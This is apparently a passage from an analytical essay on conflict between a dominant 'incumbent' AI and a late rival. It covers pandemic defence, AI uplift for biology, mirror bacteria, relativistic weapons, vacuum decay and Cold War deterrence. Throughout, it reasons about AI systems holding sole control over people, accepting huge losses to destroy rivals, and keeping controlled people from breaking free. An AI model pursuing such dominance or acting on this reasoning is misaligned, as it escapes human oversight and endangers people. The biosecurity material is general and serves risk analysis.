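The respirator plan also depends on somebody noticing the outbreak. In Patel and colleagues' silent scenario, a pathogen spreads widely before anyone shows symptoms, so the equipment would probably stay in storage while it spread.

They propose sequencing all the genetic material in a sample rather than testing for a list of known diseases. They estimate that sequencing nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day would cost about $129 million a year, and sequencing aircraft wastewater from ten airports about $131 million. They expect these figures to be accurate only to within roughly an order of magnitude. Analyzing a wastewater sample takes two days, and in that time an outbreak grows 2.4-fold if infections double every 1.6 days, as in this scenario.

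GCSP is more confident, and says untargeted sequencing can reliably detect every exponentially spreading biological threat. That claim seems too strong for any particular system, since testing swabs and wastewater could miss a disease that doesn't spread through the airways.

By 2025, American programs were testing travelers and wastewater nationwide for specific pathogens, but methods for finding unknown ones were mostly at laboratory scale. Britain had announced a system to sequence samples from hospital patients with suspected severe respiratory infections. CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore, concluded after a workshop that the technologies for a robust defense are now largely available, but nobody has yet combined them into a layered system.

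### How much AI helps each side

AI helps novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than it has so far helped them with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

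*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The AI group did not do significantly better than the internet group. The best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. One reason for the lack of a clear benefit, suggested in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), is that untrained people in biology often lack skill rather than knowledge.

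The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) notes that scientists have since shown that AI can help produce novel viruses. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found stronger performance on biology questions, though the models it tested still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

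These studies test whether AI can turn a novice into an expert. A late rival would presumably have the expertise already but lack hands, equipment and materials. An incumbent could watch for attempts to get them. GCSP estimates that secure, universal screening of DNA orders could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes Guerra's proposal to let only legitimate scientists access the biological data most open to misuse. Restrictions that were too broad could slow research.

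AI can also help defenders detect outbreaks, trace attacks and develop treatments, according to CGSR. But it will probably speed up design work more than the manufacture of respirators, so an incumbent that waits for a threat before buying equipment would lose much of the benefit.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could undermine several of these defenses at once. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

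In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. They argued that mirror bacteria might evade many immune defenses in people, animals and plants, because those defenses recognize molecules by shape. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control them.

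Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. *Alerte à la biologie miroir* (CNRS Le journal) describes mirror biology as still in its infancy. The synthetic biologist John Glass says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) that almost everyone agrees with its title. It has been harder to agree on how to prevent mirror life, partly because individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily.

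A mirror bacterium might also fail to thrive outdoors, where much of the available food would have the wrong handedness. The scientists who raised the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness. Releasing one to settle the question would be too dangerous. AI could also speed up the research enough that a mirror bacterium is built sooner than the estimated "at least a decade".

Countermeasures are also uncertain. Some drugs might work against a mirror bacterium, but treating patients wouldn't protect forests or crops. If the bacterium lived in soil and water, people would keep catching it from their surroundings even if they stopped infecting each other.

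Patel and colleagues' saturating scenario covers a pathogen of this general kind, which multiplies and persists in the environment. They consider fully enclosed suits and filtered shelters kept at higher pressure than the air outside. They think physical defense is plausible, but they mainly recommend building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well the suits and shelters would work. These defenses are therefore much less mature than respirators, and they protect people but not the ecosystems people depend on.

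Early warning would also need new methods, because the enzymes used in ordinary sequencing can't read mirror DNA. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror life.

### A pathogen cannot infect an AI

A pathogen threatens an incumbent AI only through people or ecosystems that the AI needs or values. If the incumbent is a state equipped with AI, its leaders and citizens are directly exposed. If it is an AI that still relies on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, an epidemic could disable it without directly damaging its hardware. Patel and colleagues describe how such failures spread: food depends on fertilizer, fertilizer on electricity, electricity on fuel, and fuel on transport.

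Automation can reduce this dependence on workers. The RAND report recommends studying how to automate essential services so that fewer people have to work in person during a crisis. If automation reduced the number of vital workers from 16 million to 16,000, respirators for all of them would cost at most $800,000, and the incumbent could house them in filtered buildings. If the incumbent needed no workers, a pathogen could no longer stop its machines by infecting people.

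An incumbent AI that doesn't need people may still care about them and want to protect them all. Respirators for 8.2 billion people would cost about $205 billion at $25 each. A rich incumbent could afford that, but distributing them and getting people to wear them would be much harder. If the incumbent also valued wild plants and animals, it would have no comparable way to protect them from a mirror bacterium. The same weapon would give a rival no leverage over an incumbent that neither needed nor valued living things.

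The nearest equivalent to a pathogen for an AI is malicious code that copies itself. It can spread far faster than any disease. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. But a defender can disconnect a computer, restore it from a backup or send the same repair to millions of machines within hours. Doctors can't do any of this for a human body. However, people's immune systems vary, while identical copies of an AI share every flaw, so an incumbent AI that had made itself safe from epidemics could still lose all its copies to a single shared flaw.

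## Strikes that are too fast to intercept

A defender needs time to aim an interceptor or hunt down a replicator. A weapon moving at close to the speed of light could leave the defender almost no time, because nobody can react to an attack before the light from it arrives, and the weapon would arrive soon after.

### Speed, warning and aim

Suppose a defender is watching when an attacker launches a projectile from a distance d. Light from the launch reaches the defender after d/c, where c is the speed of light, and the projectile arrives after d/v, where v is its speed. The warning time is the difference:

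d/v − d/c

At 90 percent of the speed of light (0.9c), a projectile takes 4,000 seconds to cover one light-hour. The light takes 3,600 seconds, so the defender has 400 seconds of warning. Other distances and speeds give:

| Distance | 0.1c | 0.5c | 0.9c | 0.99c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth to the Sun | 75 minutes | 8 minutes | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |
| One light-hour | 9 hours | 1 hour | 400 seconds | 36 seconds |
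| The nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 38 years | 4.2 years | 170 days | 16 days |
| The Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) | 22.5 million years | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

These are upper limits, since a defender that misses the launch has less time. A laser gives no warning at any distance.

Extra speed takes a lot of energy. One kilogram at 0.9c carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT. At 0.99c it carries nearly five times as much, and the defender's warning time falls to an eleventh of what it was at 0.9c.

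A laser beam is the fastest weapon but also the hardest to aim, because it can't turn. An attacker in Andromeda sees a target in the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict 5 million years of the target's motion. A slower projectile can steer on the way, but it gives the defender time to respond.

### War between two galaxies

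In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge worked through these trade-offs for a war between Andromeda and the Milky Way. In this scenario, each side controls its whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology, but neither has wormholes or faster-than-light travel. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit.

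The lasers would draw their power from Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around stars. If the lasers across a galaxy fired together, they might put 10³⁵ watts on a planet-sized target. They could hit anything whose path is predictable over millions of years, including stars, planets and the Dyson spheres themselves.

Millidge proposes that the defender live in billions of habitats that change course at random, fueled by fusion of hydrogen taken from its stars. If a habitat changes its speed by 100 meters per second, 5 million years later it could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of where the attacker expects it (ignoring gravity). If the attacker spread 10³⁵ watts over that whole region, the power reaching the habitat would be about a tenth as intense as sunlight at Earth.

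An AI that spreads itself out for safety thinks more slowly, because signals take longer to cross a scattered mind than a compact one. This protection might therefore have a bigger downside for an AI than for people.

Relativistic kill vehicles, which destroy by impact at a large fraction of the speed of light, carry sensors and small engines, so they can find moving habitats and choose their targets in the last tens of thousands of years of flight. The defender can use lasers to blind them and push them off course without having to destroy them.

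Early detection greatly reduces the sideways push needed to make a projectile miss. If the defender first sees a projectile moving at 0.9c when it appears one light-year away, the defender has 41 days before impact, and its first laser shot reaches the projectile with 21 days left. A push of 5 centimeters per second is then enough to make the projectile miss by 100 km. If the defender first sees it one light-hour away, the shot arrives 210 seconds before impact, and the push has to be about 475 meters per second. The projectile can steer back, so the defender may have to keep pushing until the projectile runs out of fuel.

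Invasion ships are the weakest option because they have to slow down. A rocket braking from 0.9c with an exhaust speed of 0.1c needs about 2.5 million kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrives. It also points its exhaust at the defender, possibly for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could brake against thin gas in space without fuel, but it would glow while braking.

Small self-replicating probes would be more useful to the attacker late in the war. They could settle in damaged regions, multiply, and build lasers close enough to aim well. To stop them, the defender needs a sensor network that covers its galaxy and keeps working under bombardment. Millidge also recommends keeping enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike. Wiblin adds that these weapons should be hidden, and that they would make war less attractive to the attacker, although they wouldn't help the defender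 survive the strike.

### Checking the physics

A laser beam spreads out as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is about

1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture

where the aperture is the width of the mirror or array that sends the beam. Millidge suggests apertures thousands of kilometers across and a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius. With a wavelength of one micrometer, a 300 km spot in another galaxy actually requires an aperture of about 10¹¹ meters, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

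*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, points out this mistake but overcorrects, giving the necessary aperture as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters even though it uses the same formula.

The mistake matters less than it seems, because a 10³⁵-watt beam is so powerful. With a 3,000 km aperture, the beam would be nearly 10 million km in radius when it arrived, and Earth would catch less than a millionth of it. That would still be enough to pull the planet apart in about an hour and a half. A fully focused beam would take about 2 milliseconds, rather than the "few microseconds" in Wiblin's video.

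Another objection in the critique is that a laser array the size of a galaxy can't coordinate its parts faster than light. This prevents quick changes of target, but an attacker could still send out a firing schedule 100,000 years ahead to strike a star whose position it can predict.

Millidge also suggests hiding important equipment behind a black hole, but the objection to this seems right. A black hole's gravity bends light around it and can focus the light on the far side, so an attacker could aim just past the edge and let gravity bend the beam onto the target.

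The critique's own estimate favors the defender, even though the critique disputes that deflection takes little energy. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile aside would take about 10²⁰ joules if the defender had 4,000 seconds. That ignores the time light takes to reach the defender and the laser beam takes to reach the projectile. Accounting for these delays leaves 210 seconds, so the push has to be about 19 times as strong. But launching the projectile took about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker still uses roughly 60,000 times as much energy as the defender.

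### Stealth, numbers and unknown physics

Some readers thought an attacker might hide its weapons. Millidge accepts that the glow of a galaxy's industry could hide a launch, and that a cold, dark projectile would be hard to see. But the projectile would be easier to detect once it hit dust, which the defender could spread along likely routes. At 0.9c, hitting a one-milligram grain would release the energy of 28 tons of TNT.

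Others asked what would happen if one side were a billion years ahead and launched more projectiles than the other could handle. Millidge's analysis doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the two sides are about equally capable. The anonymous critic calls the result circular for that reason, which is too harsh, since equal strength doesn't by itself mean that defense takes fewer resources than attack. But the result doesn't carry over to unequal sides without further argument, and it also assumes that the defender has already scattered its civilization.

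The difference in numbers helps an incumbent defending against a late rival, since the rival would struggle to launch enough projectiles. The second assumption is more worrying, because an incumbent that only recently took over may not have scattered anything.

There may also be weapons nobody has thought of. One reader recalled that early designers expected airplanes to behave like stable boats in the sky, and suggested that today's picture of lasers and projectiles might be just as naive. This is hard to answer, except by noting that unknown physics could help either side.

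### Neighbors and solar systems

Defense gets much of its advantage from distance. Millidge finds that defense has only a small advantage between neighboring star systems.

Between neighboring stars, for example, information takes 8.4 years in total to reach the attacker and the beam to travel back, not 5 million, so the habitat that changed its speed by 100 meters per second would be at most about 26 million km from its expected position. A laser with the full power of the Sun, spread over that whole region, would hit the habitat with nearly 130 times the sunlight Earth gets, which could heat it to about 650°C. The habitat would have to dodge much faster to be safe.

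Wiblin describes humanity today as "maximally vulnerable", because almost everything it has is on one planet with a predictable orbit. An incumbent AI would be just as vulnerable if it kept its computers and power plants on Earth or in fixed orbits around the Sun.

A late rival inside the incumbent's own solar system could give it very little warning. At 0.9c, a projectile launched from as far away as the Sun would reach Earth 55 seconds after the light from its launch. But the rival would first have to build a launcher. To reach 0.9c within the distance from the Earth to the Sun, a one-kilogram projectile would have to accelerate at about 79,000 times Earth's gravity for 13 minutes. Even with no losses, this would take an average of about 150 terawatts, roughly seven times the power humanity uses today. An incumbent paying any attention would probably notice the construction.

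A laser is easier to build but less dangerous at this scale. Suppose the rival has a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large power plant produces, and a mirror 1 km wide. At the same distance, the beam would be about seven times as bright as sunlight over a spot about 365 meters across. It might damage delicate equipment but wouldn't destroy a city.

The rival may not need relativistic weapons, because attacking from close range shortens the warning time just as speed does. A rocket traveling at 10 km per second gives 55 seconds of warning if it starts 550 km from its target, and a weapon already hidden beside the target gives even less. Relativistic weapons therefore add little to what a rival could do with ordinary ones at short range, and they are much harder to conceal.

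Strikes that are too fast to intercept would matter more if the rival escaped to another star. It would then have a whole star system's energy and materials to build with, and the incumbent would see its progress at least four years late. The incumbent would have up to 170 days' warning of a projectile at 0.9c, but none of a laser.

### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the extreme case of an attack with no defense. In physics, the vacuum is the state of lowest energy, with no particles in it. Our vacuum might be "false", meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but a state of lower energy exists beyond a barrier. If a large enough bubble of the lower state formed, it would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

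*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on whether anyone could do this deliberately, compares the process to bubbles in a fizzy drink. Making a bubble's surface takes energy, while filling its volume releases energy. A small bubble has too much surface for its volume and shrinks, but one above a critical size grows by itself.

Under the Standard Model, the best current theory of particle physics, our vacuum appears to be false, because the energy of the Higgs field (the field that gives particles their mass) seems to fall below today's level at very high field values. But *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) notes that current measurements are uncertain enough that the vacuum could still be stable. The prediction also assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond those any experiment has reached. If the vacuum is false, it should last far longer than the universe's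 current age unless something triggers its decay.

Strumia calculates that triggering vacuum decay would take only about 500 joules, less than the energy in a few grams of sugar. The difficulty is that about 1,000 Higgs bosons would have to overlap in a region billions of times smaller than a proton. Colliding two particles, at any energy, is exponentially unlikely to produce that many Higgs bosons in the right state. Heat doesn't help much either, because it also strengthens the barrier to decay.

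High-energy particles from space have been colliding for billions of years without destroying anything, which is good evidence that present and planned particle colliders are safe. But according to Strumia, no collision has ever involved many such particles at once. The universe's survival is therefore little evidence that a device that carefully brought a thousand Higgs bosons together would be safe.

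Strumia speculates about how a future collider might do it, for example with a wave of Higgs bosons converging from all sides. *Destroying the universe* gives a reason to doubt this: the colliding particles that produced the wave would have to be in an extraordinarily delicate shared state, or debris from failed collisions would probably wreck the wave.

Tiny black holes are another possible trigger, but physicists disagree about how much they would speed up decay. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) relies on calculations in which they make decay much more likely. Strumia thinks it would remain exponentially slow. Making such black holes might require collisions at the Planck energy, where gravity becomes important for individual particles. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that a very advanced civilization could perhaps reach that energy with a collider the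 size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun. *Destroying the universe* points out that the particles would be such small targets that they would hardly ever collide, and argues that producing a useful number of collisions would take engineering on the scale of a galaxy.

The essay gives a 25 percent chance that a civilization with a galaxy's resources could trigger vacuum decay, and calls it very unlikely that one with only a solar system's resources could. More than half of the 25 percent comes from possible effects of quantum gravity, for which there is no established theory, so the figure is mostly a guess.

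Experts disagree about whether our vacuum is false. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 physicists for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* and received 20 replies. Seven respondents put the chance that it is false at 70 to 95 percent, seven put it at 10 percent or less, and six said 50 percent, often to mean that nobody can know.

Stone and colleagues also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if the vacuum is false. Of the 20 who answered, eleven said there was no chance, some because they thought decay would have happened naturally by now. Five gave 90 percent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything physics allows. The published average of 18.8 percent can't be right, since those five answers alone would bring it to at least 22.5. An average is also a poor summary of a group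 in which nearly everyone chose one extreme or the other. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared headlines about dangerous colliders, and the same worry may have lowered some of the answers.

If someone could trigger vacuum decay, extra spending on defense would be useless. *The Signals of Doomsday I* investigates whether particles from the decay bubble might arrive before it does, but the bubble moves so fast that any warning would be very short, and defenders could not use it. The attacker's success would depend only on whether it had invested enough to build the trigger. Ratio-for-success would then rise without limit as the incumbent grew.

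Fleeing the bubble works only with a very long head start. A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could escape. But if a probe left at 0.99c a hundred years before the bubble formed, the bubble would catch it 9,900 years after forming. To escape, a probe would have to be much faster or much further ahead, so that the expansion of the universe kept the bubble from ever reaching it.

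Jordan Stone, who led the survey, takes almost the opposite view to Millidge in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Stone expects destruction to beat any defense at the limits of technology, giving vacuum decay as the prime example. If so, a hostile superintelligence that appeared late and didn't care about its own survival could destroy a much larger and friendlier one. The argument depends heavily on vacuum decay or something like it being possible. Stone's other examples include lasers and self-replicating probes, and Millidge describes defenses against both.

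Prevention is the only protection against a strike that is too fast to intercept. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe sent to another star carry an AI that stays stronger than anything the colonists build. It would watch for large industrial projects and new AIs, and stop any attempt to make a weapon capable of such a strike. Identical watchmen could all fail from the same flaw, but making them all different would raise the chance that at least one was defective, and one defective watchman might be enough to let a weapon be built.

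Vacuum decay would also be an awkward deterrent. It would kill the rival along with everyone else, so the incumbent would have to believe that the rival was willing to die. The incumbent would also have to believe that the device worked, even though the rival could never test it.

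## How much damage an incumbent AI would find unacceptable

A weak party can prevent a war it couldn't win if attacking it would do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth. American planners based much of their nuclear strategy on this idea during the Cold War, and they tried to quantify the harm required.

### Striking second

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, defined the main terms in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*. An assured-destruction capability is the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise attack. A first-strike capability is the ability to eliminate the other side's means of retaliation. If neither side has a first-strike capability and both can retaliate, starting a nuclear war is suicidal.

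Deterrence therefore depends on the number of weapons that would survive an attack and reach their targets, which may be far smaller than the number a state owns. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) made this point against a journalist who thought ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving on the ground at about one in a million, even in a very strong shelter.

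He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If a force had an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, it would retaliate successfully only 33 percent of the time.

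### Putting a number on "unacceptable"

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote in a December 1964 memo, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing about a quarter of its population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would be "intolerable punishment." The former defense officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith gave the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, which summarizes their book. They called it McNamara's judgment, which the president and Congress had accepted.

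The standard was probably based as much on the diminishing returns of bombing as on what Soviet leaders feared. According to Enthoven and Smith, 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of its industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent, and beyond that each extra warhead would add much less. In the 1964 memo, going from 400 warheads to 1,600 raises the share of industry destroyed only from 74 to 80 percent. So the Pentagon could use the threshold to decide when to stop buying weapons, but it's weak evidence of what would have deterred Moscow.

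The damage from a given number of warheads also depends on how concentrated the target's population is. The memo projected that by 1970 the ten largest American cities would hold about 25 percent of the American population, and the ten largest Soviet cities about 8 percent of the Soviet population.

British officials used much lower thresholds. *2012 Unacceptable Damage* (2021), published by a disarmament campaign, reports that British intelligence officials set two criteria in 1962, destroying 20 Soviet cities or only five, with Moscow included in both. Another British group calculated that it would take several hundred weapons to make the Soviet Union break down. The five-city criterion was based on the assumption that Britain could deter the Soviet Union by threatening to weaken it relative to the United States. An incumbent AI with a strong competitor would have the same reason to fear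 modest losses, but one with no competitor would not.

McNamara did not think the United States could remove this vulnerability by spending more. In 1964 he judged that the Soviet Union could prevent it from guaranteeing the survival of more than 80 percent of Americans, and could do so at lower cost. His later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* rejected a program to keep American deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union did, because it would be very expensive and probably wouldn't work.

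### North Korea's sixty warheads

Minimum deterrence means having only as many weapons as it takes to deter an attack. In *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, Fried credits the French strategist Pierre Gallois with a similar idea, "deterrence of the strong by the weak", which helped justify a small French nuclear force.

North Korea is the clearest current example of a small nuclear arsenal deterring attack. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that it has about 60 of the world's 12,187 nuclear warheads. Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, call a preemptive strike on the country "hardly thinkable" because it would almost certainly bring a nuclear response.

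North Korea benefited from deterrence before it had a nuclear arsenal, because it could endanger South Korea, a US ally. In 1994 the United States planned to strike North Korea's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. The South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with President Clinton not to do it, arguing that war would kill countless people and wreck the South Korean economy. By Kim's account, this persuaded Clinton to call off the strike.

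Park and Kidron contrast South Korea with Israel, which they think stopped Iraq, Syria and (so far) Iran from getting nuclear weapons because it was willing to accept the consequences of using force. This suggests that the attacker's tolerance for losses matters as much as the target's strength. The comparison is imperfect, though, because North Korea could probably have hurt South Korea more than Iraq or Syria could have hurt Israel.

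Nuclear weapons don't deter every kind of pressure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on which side cares more and will run greater risks. A stronger state therefore can't demand as much when the weaker one's survival is at stake, but it can still make smaller demands. In May 2025, according to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

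A much stronger power might use this room to advance in steps, each too small to justify nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this as one way around a nuclear deterrent. It also predicts that small nuclear powers will be vulnerable to economic pressure, citing North Korea's reliance on China for coal and food. Such pressure has had limited success so far. Croucher (2026), in *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man*, argues for arms control because demands for complete disarmament haven't stopped North Korea from building its arsenal.

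### When the incumbent holds back

In the simplest version, the incumbent holds back if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the rival retaliates successfully, L is what the incumbent would then lose, and G is what it gains by removing the rival.

Suppose, using invented figures, that removing the rival is worth 5 percent of everything the incumbent values, and that the rival has a 10 percent chance of retaliating successfully. If the incumbent keeps its people, factories and computers in a few cities, successful retaliation might destroy 80 percent of what it values. Its expected loss is then 8 percent, which is more than it would gain, so it doesn't attack. If it has spread out, it might lose only 2 percent, for an expected loss of 0.2 percent, so it attacks. It would attack even if retaliation were certain to succeed, because 2 percent is still less than 5. With a 5 percent gain and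 a 10 percent chance of retaliation, "unacceptable damage" means any loss above 50 percent.

Seeming more dangerous doesn't always make the rival safer, because removing it also protects the incumbent from an unprovoked attack. If the high-loss incumbent thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the rival will attack even if left alone, that adds 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80) to the gain from removing it. The total gain is then 8.2 percent, slightly more than the expected loss of 8 percent from attacking, so the incumbent attacks. To deter an attack, the rival has to seem able to do serious damage if attacked but unlikely to attack first.

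### Losing 99 percent and rebuilding

A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could accept enormous losses. Its hardware can be in many places and it can restore destroyed copies of itself from backups, so it might be willing to lose 99 percent of its side if the enemy lost everything. The remaining 1 percent could rebuild and then expand through space unopposed.

The arithmetic supports this if the incumbent cares about the distant future. Growing from 1 percent back to full size takes 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years if the incumbent's industry doubles every year. Since it recovers some output along the way, it loses the equivalent of about 5.2 years at full size. The table compares this with losing 1 percent of its resources forever, for an incumbent that had stopped growing and values every year equally:

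| Years the incumbent cares about | Share of value lost if it loses 99% and rebuilds | Share lost if it loses 1% forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0005% | 1% |

The permanent loss of 1 percent is worse than the temporary loss over any horizon longer than about 520 years. Slower rebuilding only lengthens that horizon. If industry doubled only every six years, as the number of robots recently has, the temporary loss would be about 31 years of output, and the permanent loss would be worse beyond about 3,100 years. A rival trying to deter a patient incumbent would therefore do better to threaten something irreplaceable than a large amount of ordinary industry.

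The surviving 1 percent must also be able to rebuild. A backup is of little use without computers to run it. If the survivors had computers and power but no way to make chips, they might take decades to restart growth, or fail to. A rival that understood this would aim for the few facilities that everything else depends on. It might also try to corrupt the backups, which could all share the same flaw.

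The other requirement is that nobody takes advantage of the incumbent's weakness. Suppose a third power has 5 percent of the incumbent's original strength. After the incumbent loses 99 percent, the third power is five times as strong as what is left. If both then grow at the same rate, the incumbent never catches up, so a loss it could otherwise have recovered from becomes permanent. The argument for accepting 99 percent losses is much stronger when the incumbent's only remaining opponent is the rival it is about to destroy.

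### What the incumbent wants to keep

The essay's author replied that the size of the lead an attacker needs depends on its goals. An attacker that cares mainly about the future, can easily rebuild and tolerates risk might strike with a fairly small lead. An attacker that values what already exists, such as a state that cares about its civilians, needs a lead large enough to win with almost no losses. The author doubts, for example, that a democratic United States would use AI-enabled weapons against China's government unless it was almost certain to avoid a catastrophic response.

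Human deaths are the most obvious damage an incumbent can't repair. An attack that killed 1 percent of humanity would kill about 82 million people, and later population growth wouldn't bring them back. An incumbent that valued those individuals would count the loss as permanent no matter how far ahead it planned. It would also count the loss of a forest or an old city as permanent if it valued the original rather than a copy.

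An incumbent might also depend on uninterrupted control. Suppose a month of disruption would give people or other AIs under its control a 10 percent chance of breaking free for good. The expected permanent loss would be 10 percent of its future, which over a long horizon is far more than it would lose while rebuilding. Even if copies of the incumbent survived, they might never regain control.

The loss an incumbent would find unacceptable also depends on its attitude to risk. In the first example, an incumbent that cares only about its average outcome holds back if it could lose more than 50 percent of its assets. The threshold is about 40 percent for a more cautious incumbent that considers halving its assets as bad as doubling them is good. An incumbent that cares only about ending up in sole control might ignore the size of a temporary loss. It would attack if doing so cut its chance of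 eventually losing control from 10 percent to 2 percent, even if it expected to lose most of its assets in the process.

A benevolent incumbent is easier to threaten than an indifferent one, at least when the threat is to harm people. The essay warns that this could give leaders an incentive to stop caring about people. Once machines do the work and leaders are safe, they have less reason to protect civilians and can take more risks with civilians' lives. According to the essay, this is more likely to lead to reckless bargaining and seizures of resources than to deliberate nuclear war.

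The rival also has to know what the incumbent values. Otherwise, it might threaten the incumbent's data centers when the incumbent cares mainly about people, or the reverse. The incumbent has some reason to hide its goals, but hiding them could lead the rival to underestimate what the incumbent would fight for.

### Would the rival carry out its threat?

McNamara stressed that a deterrent has to be credible as well as real. Making it credible is difficult because retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack. A rival that is already certain to die has nothing left to lose, but it gains nothing by striking back unless it wants revenge or cares about keeping its word.

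A rival AI's threat to damage the incumbent is harder to believe if the rival could survive by giving in. The British defense official Michael Quinlan saw the same problem in relying on a small nuclear force. He doubted, as quoted in Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*, that an enemy would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" just to inflict a relatively modest strike. An incumbent AI could exploit this by offering to keep the rival running under supervision, and a rival that wanted above all to survive might accept.

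The rival's values can also make its threat less believable. If the rival cares about people, the incumbent has good reason to doubt that it would release a pathogen. A threat to people is most believable from a rival that cares about them much less than the incumbent does.

One solution is to make retaliation automatic. A 2022 North Korean law provides that a nuclear strike will launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the leader's command and control (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, thinks this weakens the American threat to end the North Korean regime in response to a nuclear attack. Iran's government survived the 2026 war even though the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, American and Israeli forces had unprecedented intelligence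 on where its leaders were, and many senior figures died. Bennett expects American intelligence on North Korea's leaders to be worse.

However, a law doesn't prove that anyone would obey it, and outsiders can't easily check whether the launch would be automatic. An AI rival might do better by building a device that needs no further decision and letting the incumbent inspect it. The rival could also reveal its code, but the incumbent would then have to verify that this was the code running and that no hidden copy could override it. Inspection could also help the incumbent find the weapon or design a defense against it.

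An automatic weapon might go off by mistake, and Wohlstetter included false alarms and accidents in his first hurdle. This risk makes an unprovoked attack more likely, which in the earlier example was enough to make the incumbent strike first. The rival therefore has to persuade the incumbent that its device will work if needed and won't go off otherwise.

A rival can deter an incumbent even if its retaliation might fail. Suppose the incumbent would gain 5 percent of what it values by attacking, would lose 80 percent if the rival retaliated successfully, and isn't worried about an unprovoked attack. Any chance of successful retaliation above 6.25 percent is then enough to deter it. If the incumbent would lose only 6 percent, the chance would have to be above about 83 percent.

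### Protection for the weak, and its limits

Some participants in online discussions of AI see a benefit in weapons that nobody can defend against. North Korea's arsenal prevents the much stronger United States from simply imposing its preferences. Similarly, if a handful of people controlled the most advanced AI, one who cared about the rest of humanity could threaten to retaliate against any of the others who tried to take everyone else's resources. Superintelligent AIs might be able to make such commitments much more reliable than human promises.

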